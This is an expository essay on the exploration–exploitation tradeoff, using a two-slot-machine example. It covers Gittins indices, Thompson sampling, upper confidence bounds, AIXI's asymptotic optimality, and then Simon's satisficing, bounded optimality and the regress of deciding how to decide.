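*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) describes this way of setting up the problem and credits it to the statistician John Gittins. The state is the player's current belief, and an action is a choice of machine. The immediate reward is that machine's average payout under the belief. After seeing the payout, the player updates their belief, which becomes the next state. For our two machines, we can describe the belief by counting New's payouts and losses, so the state changes when the player chooses New but not when they choose Known.

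In this setup, exploration is ordinary planning. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected total payoff, given a prior belief that the player updates as evidence comes in. The player needs no separate motive for exploring, such as curiosity, and values a change of belief only for the payouts it makes possible.

### A price for each machine

If the player has no fixed last play, a common way to weigh future payouts is with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, each payout counts 0.9 times as much as the same payout one play earlier. A player who thinks the casino has a 10% chance of closing after each play would weigh payouts the same way. Playing Known for ever is then worth $0.6 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 6$. Playing New until it first fails and then moving to Known is worth about 6.20.

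In 1979, Gittins found a way to compare machines by setting each one against a guaranteed payment on every play, which the player could switch to at any time. A machine's Gittins index is the payment at which the player would be indifferent between switching now and playing the machine at least once more. If the machines are independent and don't change while the player ignores them, the best policy is to always play the one with the highest index.

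Known's index is 0.6. New's average is only 0.5, but its index starts at about 0.70 because a player who tries New can keep playing it if it turns out well and drop it if it turns out badly. New's starting index is higher the more the player cares about the future. It is about 0.87 with a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.5 if the player cares only about the next play.

| What New has done | Average | Index at discount 0.9 | Best choice |
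|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.70 | New |
| Paid once | 0.67 | 0.80 | New |
| Failed once | 0.33 | 0.50 | Known |
| Paid once, failed once | 0.50 | 0.63 | New |

The last row shows that good exploration is selective. New's average is back to 0.5, but a player with this discount factor should still try it again, whereas after a single loss the player should leave.

The optimal player never needs to choose a machine at random. Qu and colleagues point out that the expected discounted total, like the average payout from a single play, is linear in the probabilities of choosing each machine.

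An agent that values information for its own sake could also explore without acting randomly. Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, add a term to the agent's objective for how much information its current state and action give about what will happen next. They also include a cost for complicated policies, which produces a form of softmax. As the weight on that cost shrinks to zero, the randomness normally disappears, but the agent still makes detours to interesting states, whereas an ordinary softmax agent would stop exploring. Still and Precup's agent would give up reward for information that it could never use to get a reward, while the Bayes-optimal player wouldn't. They justify the extra term by arguing that the environment may change, so it helps to know more than the present task requires. An agent that expected such changes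 could include them in its prior instead.

### Three common ways to explore

Most programs that explore don't work out the Bayes-optimal policy. They use simpler rules, which we can compare with the optimal one.

Epsilon-greedy usually picks the machine with the higher average payout and sometimes picks one at random. It differs from the Bayes-optimal policy in nearly every respect. The player explores at the same rate throughout, even on the last play and even when there is nothing left to learn. If New turns out to be the better machine, the player still sometimes picks Known, whose payout rate was certain from the start.

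**Upper confidence bounds** are a form of optimism. In the version that Qu and colleagues describe, the player takes these steps before play number $t$:

1. For each machine, work out its average payout so far.
2. Add a bonus of $\sqrt{2 \ln t / N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the player has tried that machine.
3. Play the machine with the highest total.

A machine's bonus falls when the player tries it and slowly rises while the player neglects it. A machine can therefore be worth playing because it has done well or because the player has little evidence about it. This exploration involves no randomness. But the bonus doesn't depend on how many plays are left or on whether the information could change a later choice.

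Suppose the player gives Known no bonus, since its rate is certain, and New never pays. The player will play New sixteen times in a row before trying Known. They will return to New on plays 18, 22 and 26, and then less and less often.

**Thompson sampling** dates from a 1933 paper by William Thompson on choosing medical treatments. The player draws one possible payout rate for New at random from their current beliefs and acts as if it were the true rate, choosing New if it is above 0.6 and Known otherwise. After seeing the result, the player updates their beliefs and draws again.

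The player therefore chooses each machine with the probability that it is the better one. For New, that probability is 40% at first, 64% after a payout and 16% after a loss. This is probability matching, which lost the football captain goals, but the captain had nothing to learn. The player's probabilities change with the evidence, and the choices gradually concentrate on the better machine.

Researchers usually judge such rules by their regret, the amount the player loses on average by not knowing from the start which machine is best. Agrawal and Goyal (2011) proved in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* that the expected regret of Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. An epsilon-greedy player with a fixed $\varepsilon$ keeps losing the same amount per play, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of plays.

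| Rule | Average total over four plays | Plays of New in 10,000 if it never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher average | 2.400 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 2.391 | about 500 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.325 | about 9 |
| Upper confidence bounds | 2.000 | 52 |

The best possible average over four plays is 2.433. All three exploratory rules do worse than never exploring, and the player who uses upper confidence bounds plays New every time, regardless of the results. This is a harsh test, because the rules were designed for long runs. But it shows that we can't defend a rule by saying only that exploration is sometimes optimal. The calculation for four plays supports trying New once and abandoning it if it fails, and none of the three rules does that.

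### Can optimism be rational?

By the usual standard, an optimistic player makes a mistake whenever they choose a machine with a lower index because it might be very good. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) changes that standard. It starts with rules for accepting and rejecting bets. In the strict version, a bet is acceptable to an agent exactly when the opposite side is rejectable. Together with three other conditions, this implies that the agent has a single set of probabilities and maximises expected utility.

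In their looser version, an agent must accept at least one side of every bet and may be willing to accept either. They allow this for two reasons. The agent takes bets one at a time, so nobody can combine both sides into a sure loss. And if an agent sees the results only of bets it accepts, it has to accept some to learn. An agent that satisfies the looser conditions behaves as if it had several sets of probabilities and accepted a bet when any of them made the bet look good.

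Suppose one option will return between 0.7 and 0.8, and another between 0.2 and 0.85. If every value in each range is equally likely, an agent choosing only once should take the first option, which averages 0.75 against 0.525. An optimist may take the second because it could return 0.85. But neither agent should choose an option known to return between 0 and 0.3, because even 0.3 is less than the other options are likely to return. Sunehag and Hutter therefore criticise programs with phases of pure exploration, which try whatever is most uncertain even when it is sure to be bad.

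Their simplest guarantee is for an agent that has a finite list of possible worlds, all deterministic and one of them true. The agent picks the world in which it could do best and follows the best plan for that world. If it observes something that contradicts that world, it crosses the world off and picks again. This can happen only a limited number of times. After that, the agent does as well as it expects to in the best remaining world, which is at least as well as it could do if it knew which world was true.

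In one of their examples, an agent stands at the first of six positions in a line. The reward per step is 0 at the first position, −1 at each of the next four, and either 1 or −1 at the last. If both possibilities are equally likely, a Bayes-optimal agent walks to the end only if its discount factor is above about 0.93. The optimist plans as if the last position were certain to be good, so it goes if its discount factor is above about 0.84. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the optimist goes and the Bayesian stays. The Bayesian then never learns whether the last position is good, while the optimist finds out but loses reward if it is bad.

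Optimism is consistent under the looser axioms, but the agent no longer has one set of beliefs and one utility function that together explain all its choices. The axioms also don't imply that the optimist will earn more reward on average under any particular prior, because no policy can do better than the Bayes-optimal one by that measure.

### What does Thompson sampling optimise?

An optimistic agent's aim is easy to see, but it is harder to say why Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world at random, should balance learning against collecting reward. Qu and colleagues tried to explain this by finding an objective for which Thompson sampling is the best choice at each step.

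They write $x$ for the average payout on the next play, which depends on how the player mixes the two machines. For a choice between machines with payout rates $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they prove that Thompson sampling chooses the $x$ that minimises

$$\big(\mathbb{E}\max(\theta_1,\theta_2) - x\big)^2 + \nu x.$$

The first term is the square of the player's expected regret on the next play, and it is smallest when the player is greedy. The second term counts against greedy play because it increases with $x$. Its weight, $\nu$, is the covariance between the size of the gap between the machines and a variable that is $+1$ if the first machine is better and $-1$ if the second is.

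This covariance measures how much the player's uncertainty about which machine is better matters. It equals the variance of the $\pm1$ variable multiplied by the average, over the two machines, of what the player would lose by choosing that machine when the other is better. The variance is highest when each machine is equally likely to be better and zero when the player is sure.

For Known and New, the variance is 0.96. The machines differ by 0.2 on average if New is better and by 0.3 if it is worse. The average of these differences is 0.25, so $\nu = 0.96 \times 0.25 = 0.24$. A player who knew the better machine in advance would average 0.68 per play. Minimising $(0.68 - x)^2 + 0.24x$ gives $x = 0.56$, which the player gets by choosing New 40% of the time. This agrees with the original rule.

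The added term fades as the player learns. Once the player is nearly sure which machine is better, $\nu$ is close to zero and the player is almost greedy. So this objective explains why the randomness declines, which an entropy bonus can't do because it represents a fixed liking for variety.

However, we could make almost any rule fit this formula by choosing the right $\nu$. An epsilon-greedy player averages 0.595 on the first play, which is the minimum if $\nu$ is 0.17. The result is informative because one formula for $\nu$ gives Thompson sampling for every belief the player might have, and because that formula measures something we can recognise. If we could choose a new $\nu$ for each belief, the objective would be no more informative than an indicator utility.

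Qu and colleagues also show that small changes to the formula can stop the player from exploring. If we halve $\nu$ for our player, the minimum moves to $x = 0.62$. The player can't average more than 0.6, so they choose Known every time and never find out about New. For every multiple of $\nu$ other than 1, there is some prior under which the player commits fully to one machine although the other might be better.

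Finding an objective for each step doesn't make the player a global maximiser. To see what a global maximiser would do, Qu and colleagues looked for the policy that minimises the total squared regret over all future plays. They chose this total because it puts a limit on the ordinary regret after any number of plays, so the player doesn't need to know when the game will end. When one of the two machines has a known payout rate, they have an exact formula for this policy. We can apply it to our player:

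| Situation | Chance of New under Thompson sampling | Chance of New that minimises squared regret |
|---|---|---|
| First play | 40% | 80% |
| After one payout | 64% | 100% |
| After one loss | 16% | 8% |

Thompson sampling explores too little on the first play, and after that it responds too weakly to the evidence. Qu and colleagues explain that it measures uncertainty when it should measure how much earning and learning conflict. If the machine with the higher expected payout is also the one the player knows less about, there is no conflict and the player should choose it. In one of their examples, one machine's average payout has an expected value of 1 with a standard deviation of 10, and the other's has an expected value of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Thompson sampling would choose the second machine 42% of the time, although it has the lower expected payout and the player would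 learn almost nothing from playing it.

In their simulations, both machines started with unknown payout rates, and a close approximation to the best policy for squared regret had about 30% less ordinary regret than Thompson sampling after 20 plays. A one-step improvement to Thompson sampling, which chooses the best current probabilities assuming the player will use the original rule afterwards, closed about 90% of the gap.

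The policy that minimises squared regret still randomises. This is consistent with the linearity argument, because the player squares the average regret before drawing a machine, so the objective isn't linear in the probabilities. The objective is unusual, since a player who wanted only payouts would square the regret only for the convenient guarantee this gives over many possible horizons. So we can describe an agent that explores at random as a global optimiser, but its objective is no longer the expected number of payouts.

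### Giving up on the better machine

A Bayes-optimal player can also explore too little, at least in the view of someone who knows the machines' true odds. With a discount factor of 0.9, our player tries New and switches to Known if the first play fails. Playing Known gives the player no new information, so their beliefs never change again and they never return to New.

New has a 40% chance of being the better machine. When it is better, it pays 80% of the time on average, so 20% of the time it fails on the first play and the player never plays it again. If New's true rate is 0.9, the player then earns 0.3 less per play, on average, than New would have paid.

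The player is right to leave New after one loss, even though they know it may be the better machine. By trying it again, they would give up 0.267 on average. Even if a second try revealed New's exact rate, they could expect to gain only 0.021 on each later play, because the rate is now unlikely to be above 0.6. The later plays have a total weight of 9 at this discount factor, so the information is worth at most 0.19.

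In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) proved that this happens more generally. As Qu and colleagues report his results, a player who maximises discounted payoff is certain to settle on one machine eventually, and has some chance of settling on the wrong one. Economists call this incomplete learning. More patience makes it less likely, but a long enough run of bad luck will still drive the player away from the better machine.

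An agent with far wider beliefs can also stop exploring. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average in any of these environments. Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it doesn't, and extended the result to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that the key to the proof was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

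How much a Bayesian agent explores depends heavily on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a "dogmatic" prior that can stop an agent from taking any exploratory action, as long as the agent expects its current policy to keep earning more than some small amount of reward.

In a simple version, the player suspects that the casino will throw out anyone who touches New and pay them nothing. Without that risk, even a player who could learn New's exact rate immediately would average only 0.68 per play, or 6.8 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. If the player puts the chance of being thrown out at one in eight, trying New is worth at most $\tfrac78 \times 6.8 = 5.95$. Known is worth 6, so the player always chooses Known and never discovers that the suspicion was false.

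*AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to software for such agents, states a general theorem that resembles the indicator utility: for any computable policy, some prior that includes every computable environment makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones, for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen level. So an observer can rationalise almost any policy by choosing suitable beliefs, without changing the utility function. An agent with these beliefs may never discover that they are wrong, because AIXI's estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the truth, and its remaining errors can only be about things it never tries.

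### Optimal on average or optimal in the end

A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it might face, it eventually does as well as the best policy could from that point on. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish a strong version, in which the shortfall goes to zero, from a weak version, in which the shortfall's average over time does. An agent that meets only the weak version can explore for ever if it does so less and less often.

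Bayes-optimality and asymptotic optimality can conflict because they measure different things. A Bayes-optimal player maximises average reward over their prior, with less weight on later plays. At a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first fifty plays carries about 0.5% of the total weight, so a player who uses the wrong machine from then on loses very little by this measure. Asymptotic optimality does not depend on the first fifty plays, or even the first million, but it requires eventual success even in environments that the agent thought very unlikely.

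A long-run average has a similar limitation. Qu and colleagues cite the statistician Herbert Robbins's observation that a player who wants the highest long-run average must keep trying every machine forever. But a player who wastes the first million plays has the same average as one who doesn't. Cumulative regret is a finer measure because it counts those losses.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy that gives a single action for each history can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, if its discounting is computable. They illustrated the difficulty with an agent that can press "up" or "down". In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives none, so to become optimal the agent must eventually stop making long runs of down. A second environment is identical until after the agent has stopped. From then on, a long enough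 run of down unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press of down. The agent sees the same results in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never finds the larger reward.

With ordinary discounting, a weakly optimal policy exists, though no computer could run it exactly. The agent usually follows the best plan for the first environment on its list that is consistent with its history. Occasionally it acts at random, in bursts that become rarer and longer. Single random actions wouldn't be enough, because the agent has to choose "down" several times in a row to find the hidden reward.

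*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard by randomising. An agent with a fixed rule is either about to explore or not, and its expected payoff falls short each time it is. A random agent can keep exploring forever while its chance of exploring at any given moment shrinks towards zero.

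*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) reports that Thompson sampling meets the weak standard in general environments. Cohen and colleagues give an intuitive explanation. The agent draws a possible environment from its beliefs and follows the best plan for that environment, for a longer period each time. Its belief in the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent draws that environment repeatedly and becomes familiar with the best plan for it. If a false environment would allow a better outcome, the agent will eventually draw it, test whether that outcome occurs, and lower its belief in that environment.

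Epsilon-greedy isn't reliable here, even if the chance of exploring falls slowly. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may fail to learn about something that becomes visible less and less often.

AIXI's defenders can propose adding exploration, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling as one way to do it. The added exploration repairs the long-run guarantee, but it makes the agent take actions that are worse by its own prior and discounting. We therefore can't explain this part of its exploration with a single fixed prior and discount factor. We need another objective, such as a guarantee that holds in every environment on a list.

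It isn't clear that an agent should want the guarantee of strong asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues proved that if no course of action leads to nearly perfect rewards for ever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will eventually either cause each possible event or lose the ability to cause it. These events include its own destruction, because the agent has to keep testing whether some dangerous action leads to something better.

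An agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit can still count as asymptotically optimal, because the definition compares it with the best policy from its current position, and no policy could do better from there. A Bayesian agent that stops exploring because the next experiment looks too dangerous may not be asymptotically optimal, even if it is making the better choice.

The conflict is mildest where every mistake is reversible. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that a Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal if it can always get from any state to any other, the rules depend only on the current state, and it looks further and further ahead as time passes. Reversibility is not enough without this growing horizon. Our player can always go back to New, but with a constant discount factor they never look far enough ahead to find it worthwhile.

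### The cost of an exact answer

Even an agent that accepts its prior and its discount factor usually can't work out the Bayes-optimal policy. For Known and New, there are only 5,151 possible combinations of payouts and losses over a hundred plays. If both machines are unknown, there are about 4.6 million, and with ten unknown machines there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$. The Gittins index avoids this growth by treating each machine separately, but it stops working if the machines are related or change while the player isn't playing them.

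Outside such tidy problems, an agent may have to consider what it would learn from each action and how that would affect its choices much later. Sunehag and Hutter say that computing the best actions is typically too hard, even approximately. Their example is MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI with a much smaller set of possible environments. With a discount factor of 0.99999, it should look about 100,000 steps ahead, but it simulates play only to the end of the current game.

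An agent that plans for one game when it will play a thousand undervalues information, just as our player would if they treated each of four plays as the last. It may settle on a poor strategy because trying a better one would lose it more than it could gain back within a single game. MC-AIXI-CTW addresses this by choosing some of its moves at random.

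## Are rules of thumb optimal once the cost of deciding is counted?

An agent that can't work out the best policy has to use something simpler, such as a rule of thumb. This usually leads to worse choices than a full calculation would, but it saves time and effort. If we subtract the time and effort spent deciding from what the agent gets, some rules of thumb are exactly optimal. Explaining how the agent could find such a rule is harder, because choosing a rule also takes time and effort.

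### When good enough is best

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes a chooser who divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, examines options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. Economists now call this satisficing, and the dividing line is the chooser's aspiration level.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about $10^{24}$ legal ways. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than a hundred lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

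Another of his examples is someone selling a house who regards any price above \$15,000 as satisfactory. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. This may answer the objection that a rational seller should care about the difference between \$16,000 and \$25,000.

Suppose a seller can collect any number of offers. Each offer costs 0.02 to obtain and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of earlier offers. Let $V$ be the seller's expected return from continuing, after costs, if they follow the best rule. Turning down an offer leaves the seller with the same prospects as before, so $V$ never changes, and the seller should accept any offer of at least $V$.

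To find $V$, consider what one more offer would add for a seller who could already count on $V$. The offer is higher than $V$ with probability $1-V$, and then it is higher by $(1-V)/2$ on average. At the right value of $V$, this expected gain equals the cost of the offer:

$$(1-V)\times\frac{1-V}{2} = 0.02.$$

So $(1-V)^2 = 0.04$ and $V = 0.8$. One offer in five reaches 0.8, so the seller needs five offers on average and pays 0.1 for them. The accepted offer averages 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after this cost.

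| Accept the first offer of at least | Average number of offers | Average price | Average after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.783 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

No other policy does better. A seller who always collects a fixed number of offers and then takes the highest should collect six, but this gives only 0.737 after costs, even if all six buyers are willing to wait. The satisficing seller is maximising the price minus the cost of finding it. An onlooker who considered only the price might think the seller accepted 0.81 too early, since the next offer could easily have been 0.95.

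This calculation uses facts that a real seller may not have. Simon derived the same principle for his house seller, whose best acceptance price on any day equals the expected value of carrying on. He pointed out that calculating this price requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. In our example, if no buyer would pay more than 0.7, a seller who insisted on 0.8 would keep paying for offers forever. The best minimum price would be about 0.53.

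Simon expected ordinary sellers to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, but he didn't claim that this was optimal. He wrote that we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if people knew the costs of searching, but that in general they don't.

### Satisficing as part of a whole life

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing and optimising as different rules for when to stop looking. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. An optimiser looks at everything on the counter, or as much as time allows, and then takes the best meal found. A subtler optimiser stops when the likely benefit of looking further no longer justifies the time and effort. The subtler optimiser and the satisficer may choose the same meal, but only the optimiser needs an estimate of the chance of finding a better one.

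Schmidtz still thinks that satisficing can serve a kind of optimising. Looking for a house takes time away from work, family and everything else, so a person who wants their life as a whole to go well needs to limit either how long they look or how much they demand of the house. Schmidtz describes a man who listed the features he wanted and resolved to buy the first house with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, so he bought it.

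Schmidtz's global optimiser tries to make their whole life go as well as possible, while a local optimiser tries to do this for one part of it. (Elster's global maximiser is an agent that can wait and use indirect strategies.) A global optimiser will often satisfice, especially when a satisfactory option is almost as good as the best, as with toothpaste.

We can describe a shopper's aspiration levels as serving a wider plan without supposing that the shopper has compared whole lives, but the pattern of their choices should give this description some support. If someone searches for months for a house but takes the first tolerable toothpaste, their aspiration levels seem to serve such a plan. Someone who did the reverse would be harder to describe this way.

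The philosopher Michael Slote, whom Schmidtz was answering, denied that satisficing has to serve a wider plan. In his example, someone selling a house accepts a good offer at once, although they could wait a few days for a higher one without loss or risk. The seller accepts because they have modest wants, not because they are anxious or dislike haggling. If Slote is right, some satisficers aren't optimising at any level.

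Schmidtz suspects that this seller seems sensible because turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets. He also considers a seller who receives offers of \$200,000 and \$210,000 at the same time, finds both satisfactory, and prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking the smaller offer by saying it is satisfactory, because the larger one is too. Slote replied that people can be rational without having a reason for every choice, as when someone grabs one blouse from a cupboard full of similar ones. Schmidtz agrees about the blouse, since a person running late has better things to do than compare blouses. But he thinks it is irrational to take an option while recognising that another is clearly better.

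This may show that Slote's seller is irrational, but such sellers could still exist. If a seller won't wait a few days for a free chance of a higher price, but takes the higher price when both offers arrive together, we can describe them as a maximiser only by making the outcomes depend on how the offers arrived, as with Allais's lotteries. A utility of 1 for every satisfactory price and 0 for every other price would give the seller no reason to wait, but would also make them indifferent between \$200,000 and \$210,000. A seller with a taste for moderation should prefer \$200,000 even when both offers arrive together.

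Sometimes there is no best plan. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so much every day that it is always better to wait one more day. But never drinking the wine is worse than drinking it on any day, so the sensible thing is to pick a date, such as New Year's Eve, and drink it then. An immortal who wants only the best wine can't be a global maximiser, because every plan has a better alternative.

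### Aspirations that adjust

Simon suggested that people's aspiration levels rise when they easily find satisfactory options and fall when they don't. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) proved in *Case-Based Optimization* that a rule of this kind can lead an agent to the best option in the long run, even though the agent never estimates a probability or plans ahead.

Their agent chooses by remembering past cases. When it faces the same problem repeatedly, it scores each option by subtracting its current aspiration level from the payoff it received each time it chose that option, then adding up the results. An untried option scores 0. The agent chooses the option with the highest score.

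Suppose one machine always pays 0.5 and another always pays 0.6. If the player's aspiration level is fixed at 0.4 and they start with the worse machine, its score rises by 0.1 on every play. The other machine's score stays at 0, so the player never tries it.

If the aspiration level is fixed at 1, both machines fall short of it. Each play lowers the worse machine's score by 0.5 or the better one's by 0.4, so the player keeps switching to whichever has the higher score and uses the worse machine 44% of the time.

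Now suppose the player starts the level at 1 and gradually lowers it towards the best average payoff so far, which is 0.6 once they have tried both machines. At a level of 0.61, the machines fall short by 0.11 and 0.01 per play, so their scores are equal when the worse machine has had one play in twelve. This share shrinks towards zero as the level approaches 0.6.

Gilboa and Schmeidler call an agent "realistic" if it moves its aspirations towards the best average it has achieved, and "ambitious" if it starts with high aspirations or keeps raising them from time to time. They prove two results for an agent with a finite number of options, where each option's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution with a finite mean and variance:

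- If the agent is realistic and starts with high enough aspirations, the share of its choices that go to the options with the highest average payoff tends to 1, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. How high is high enough depends on the payoffs and on the probability we want.
- If the agent is realistic but also sometimes sets its aspirations a fixed amount above its best average, the share tends to 1 with certainty (probability 1), wherever its aspirations start. It must never stop doing this, but must do it more and more rarely, so that such occasions become a negligible fraction of the total.

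An agent needs to be both realistic and ambitious. A realistic agent without ambition may stay with a poor option forever, and an agent that starts with very high aspirations and never lowers them uses all the options about equally often.

The occasional increases make the agent explore without intending to. Unlike the Bayes-optimal player with a constant discount factor, it can't give up on the better machine for good. But the result concerns only the eventual share of choices, so the agent may lose a great deal first. The result also requires the same problem to come up forever. It gives no guarantee in new situations, where what the agent learns may be out of date before it can use it, and Gilboa and Schmeidler designed their theory mainly for those situations.

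### The best program for a limited machine

We could ask whether an agent is running the best program it could run, instead of whether each of its actions is the best one. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz introduced this idea in 1987 and called it bounded optimality. Das (2006) explains in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* that a program is boundedly optimal if no other program with the same resources, in the same environment, would choose actions with a higher expected utility.

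Suppose a program has 60 seconds to answer 30 questions worth one point each. A rule of thumb takes one second and is right 80% of the time. A full analysis takes ten seconds and is always right. The program can't predict which answers the rule will get wrong.

| Method | Time used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full analysis until time runs out | 60 seconds | 6 |
| Rule of thumb for every question | 30 seconds | 24 |
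| Three full analyses and 27 quick answers | 57 seconds | 24.6 |

The last method is the best combination of the two. It gets between five and six questions wrong on average, and someone with more time could correct every mistake. But a program that avoided those mistakes by analysing more questions would run out of time and lose more points than it gained.

Under bounded optimality, a crude rule can be better than a sophisticated one. Das describes a simulated contest run by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, in which a satisficing method matched or beat more elaborate statistical procedures. He comments that the simple method must either be a better way of drawing inferences or have useful information about its environment built in. The seller's rule is an example of the second, because 0.8 reflects the cost and distribution of offers.

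Whether an agent is boundedly optimal depends on the problems we expect it to face. An agent with many tasks may do best to use methods that need little computation for all of them, even if it would use a more demanding one for any single task alone. Das suggests that some apparent mistakes in human reasoning might come from a brain that is boundedly optimal in this way. This could be true, but we'd need separate evidence about the brain's limits and the problems it evolved to solve.

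Bounded optimality spares the agent a difficult calculation by having the designer choose its program. But finding the best program is also usually too hard, even for a designer who knows the problems and the machine.

### Deciding how to decide

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes a worry that Savage expressed in 1967. A person asked to bet on a remote digit of π already knows enough, in principle, to work it out. According to expected utility theory, they should therefore bet as if they had worked it out, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether this would lead to a paradox.

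In 1996, the economist John Conlisk argued that economists should count the cost of deciding, because economics studies how people use scarce resources and human thought is one of them. As Das reports the argument, an agent facing a problem $P$ should solve a larger problem, $F(P)$, which includes the cost of thinking about $P$. But thinking about $F(P)$ is costly too, so the agent should solve $F(F(P))$, then $F(F(F(P)))$, and so on. Das adds that researchers who include the cost of thinking nearly always ignore this regress and assume that $F(P)$ is good enough.

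Suppose our seller has a hunch that 0.7 would be a good level. Calculating the right level would raise the average result by 0.017 and cost 0.01, so it is worth doing, but the seller doesn't know this yet. Suppose also that deciding whether to calculate costs 0.005, and that each further decision about whether to decide costs half as much as the one before. The calculation and all the decisions together cost 0.02, so a seller who could complete them would do worse than one who followed the hunch. If every decision cost the same, the total would be infinite.

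Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, uses a regress like this to argue that optimising is irrational in some circumstances. This goes further than Simon and many others, who deny that rational agents have to optimise but accept that optimising is one way of being rational. Mongin's argument uses a simple model of a firm, adapted from work he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988, and he admits that the conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. The result for our seller also depends on the assumptions. If each level of decision cost a quarter as much as the one before, the series would cost only 0.013 and the calculation would be worthwhile.

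One could answer that optimising is only a theorist's description, so the agent doesn't have to go through any of these levels. Mongin thinks that the regress, properly stated, counts against this version too. The regress is a problem for a theorist who claims to have included every cost of deciding. But a theorist who lists some rules, with a cost for each, can still say which one is best.

### Can the hierarchy close?

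Lipman tried to solve the problem from the theorist's side. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between \$100 and a sum that is \$0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and \$200 if it isn't. The agent knows the rule but not which sum it gives. Lipman treats this like uncertainty about the world, although one of the possibilities is logically impossible. He treats calculation as a way of ruling possibilities out.

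The theorist then builds up a list of everything the agent could do:

1. Start with the actions, which are to take the \$100 or the unknown sum.
2. Add the procedures for choosing between them, such as testing the number on a computer first.
3. The agent may not know how well these procedures work or what they cost, so add the procedures for finding out, such as consulting a book of algorithms.
4. Continue until the list already contains every procedure for resolving the agent's uncertainty about the items on it.

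Step 4 may never end. Combining all the finite levels is enough if we make strong assumptions, for example that there is a limit on the number of steps in a procedure, that each calculation has only finitely many possible results, and that each calculation can depend on only finitely many parts of the agent's uncertainty. Without such assumptions, there may be a procedure that makes a calculation from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, and so on. This procedure doesn't belong to any finite level, so it isn't on the combined list.

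Lipman therefore extends the sequence beyond all the finite levels, using transfinite numbers, and proves that it always closes eventually. His proof still requires a limit on how much a single calculation can reveal, but this limit can be infinite. The agent doesn't have to think through the sequence, which is only the theorist's way of constructing the list.

Lipman assumes that the agent chooses whatever it perceives to be best from the complete list. So it is consistent to say that an agent has limited rationality and chooses the optimal way of coping with its limits. But "optimal" here means best as the agent sees it, and the agent may be badly mistaken. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the list for a real agent or how to find out what the agent perceives.

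An observer who is free to assume anything about the agent's perceptions can describe any choice as optimal, much as a suitable prior can make it optimal for an agent never to explore. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to explain behaviour. Lipman acknowledges that useful predictions would need further assumptions.

### What can stop the regress?

People do stop deliberating after a few levels at most. Lin (2014) describes the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop.

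The rule at which an agent stops may be optimal even if the agent hasn't optimised it. A seller whose parents taught them to accept any offer above 0.8 does as well as one who calculated that number, without the effort of calculating it. We can call both sellers' behaviour optimal, but the first seller has no guarantee that it is. So the regress is a problem for the claim that an agent has chosen optimally at every level, but not for the claim that its behaviour is the best available.

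Schmidtz offers two answers to the regress. The first is that we often don't decide how long to deliberate, just as we don't decide how long to sleep. We think about our lives as a whole when our goals conflict, and we stop when we have resolved the conflict or when something more urgent comes up, such as hunger. The second is that we can decide how much time to give to thinking about our lives without needing a higher level, because this thinking is one of the activities that make up our lives. The first answer seems more convincing, because deliberation ends without a decision about when to stop. In the second, we still have to spend some time deciding how much time to spend.

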